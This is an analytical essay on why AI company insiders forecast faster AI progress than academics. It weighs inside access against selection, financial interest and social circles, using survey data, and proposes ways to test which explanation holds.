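AI company leaders expect faster progress than most academics do, and in the past 18 months events have been closer to the leaders' view. That view could come from what they see inside their companies. But people who expect fast progress may also be more likely to join a frontier company, company staff profit when others share their optimism, and people tend to adopt the views of colleagues and friends.

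A head start by itself explains little of the gap between the experts' and the leaders' AGI dates. Buck and Anders guess that an insider is 2.5 months ahead, while the experts' date is about 20 years later than the leaders'. To explain more of the gap, access would have to change what insiders think about the rate of progress. For the time horizon to grow from three hours to 2,000, roughly a year of human work, it has to double 9.4 times, which takes about 66 months at seven months per doubling and 38 at four. Switching from the slower trend to the faster one therefore brings the date forward by 28 months, compared with 2.5 for the head start.

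Insiders have some advantage in judging the trend. In early 2025, Todd writes, it was unclear whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, and staff training the next reasoning models had better evidence about this than outsiders. But the AI Digest forecasters made good predictions for 2025 using public results and no inside information. Willingness to extend a recent trend seems to have mattered more than inside information, at least for forecasts about benchmarks.

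Some findings point to selection. Field and colleagues heard in their interviews that believers in rapid progress were moving from universities to frontier companies. Anthropic's survey also fits this explanation, because its staff agreed with the public about what AI can do today but disagreed about the future. If the two groups differed mainly in what they had seen, they might be expected to disagree about the present too. Still, the employees may have answered the questions about today's AI with public models in mind, and they reported saving far more time with AI than the public did, which is a difference in experience.

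The evidence on social circles is weak. About 28% of LEAP's respondents had ties to effective altruism, a movement many of whose members worry about advanced AI, compared with 14% of those invited. Murphy and colleagues reduced these respondents' weight to 12% of the sample, and the overall results did not change meaningfully. But this adjustment could only have revealed a large effect. If members of the movement gave forecasts 10 percentage points higher than everyone else, cutting their share from 28% to 12% would lower the average by 1.6 points.

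Company leaders' clearest errors are on the optimistic side, which helps them raise money. But optimists with nothing to sell would make the same errors. The AI Digest forecasters, most of whom had no company to promote, also expected more progress on software repair than occurred.

The most direct way to separate these explanations would be to follow the same people before and after they join a frontier company. Suppose researchers who later join give AI an average 50% chance of automating most programming by 2030, while similar researchers who stay at universities give it 30%. A year after the move, the averages are 70% and 40%, so the gap has grown from 20 percentage points to 30. Selection can account for the original 20 points, because the researchers who joined were more optimistic before they had any access. Only the additional 10 points could come from something that happened at the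 company.

Those 10 points could still reflect access, money or new colleagues, but each should leave a different pattern:

| Explanation | Change after joining | Effect on accuracy | Change after leaving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection | None beyond that of similar outsiders | None | None |
| Access | Quick, especially about the company's own next models | Better | The advantage fades within months |
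| Financial interest | Larger in public statements than in private forecasts with prizes for accuracy | Worse | Smaller after selling any shares |
| Social circle | Gradual, and similar in friends without access | Could go either way | Slow, if the friendships last |

A weakness of the comparison is that a change of mind might have caused the move. Someone might be impressed by a new model in March, apply for a job in April and start in June. The earlier forecast should therefore come from well before the application. A good comparison group would be people who turned down an offer from a frontier company, since they were attractive to the same employers and probably interested in the same work.

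LEAP could already collect some of this evidence because it records where its panelists work and repeats old questions. In spring 2026, the institute repeated a question about AI's effect on society by 2040, nine months after first asking it. On the answer scale, 8 stands for a technology as important as electricity. Among people who answered both times, the average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters, so outsiders can change their minds without changing jobs. Any study of people who join a company has to subtract this general shift. If 5% of LEAP's 339 experts joined frontier companies each year, there would be about 50 people to study after three years.

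The institute could run a quicker test, without anyone changing jobs, by asking employees of OpenAI and Anthropic to predict how each company's next model will score on ten benchmarks. Employees have inside knowledge of their own company's next model but not of the other's. The institute would seal the answers until both models are public so that nobody reveals a secret. If employees predict their own company's scores much more accurately than their competitor's, access is helping them. If they are equally optimistic about both and no more accurate about their own, the difference between them and academics probably comes from who they are or whom they talk to.
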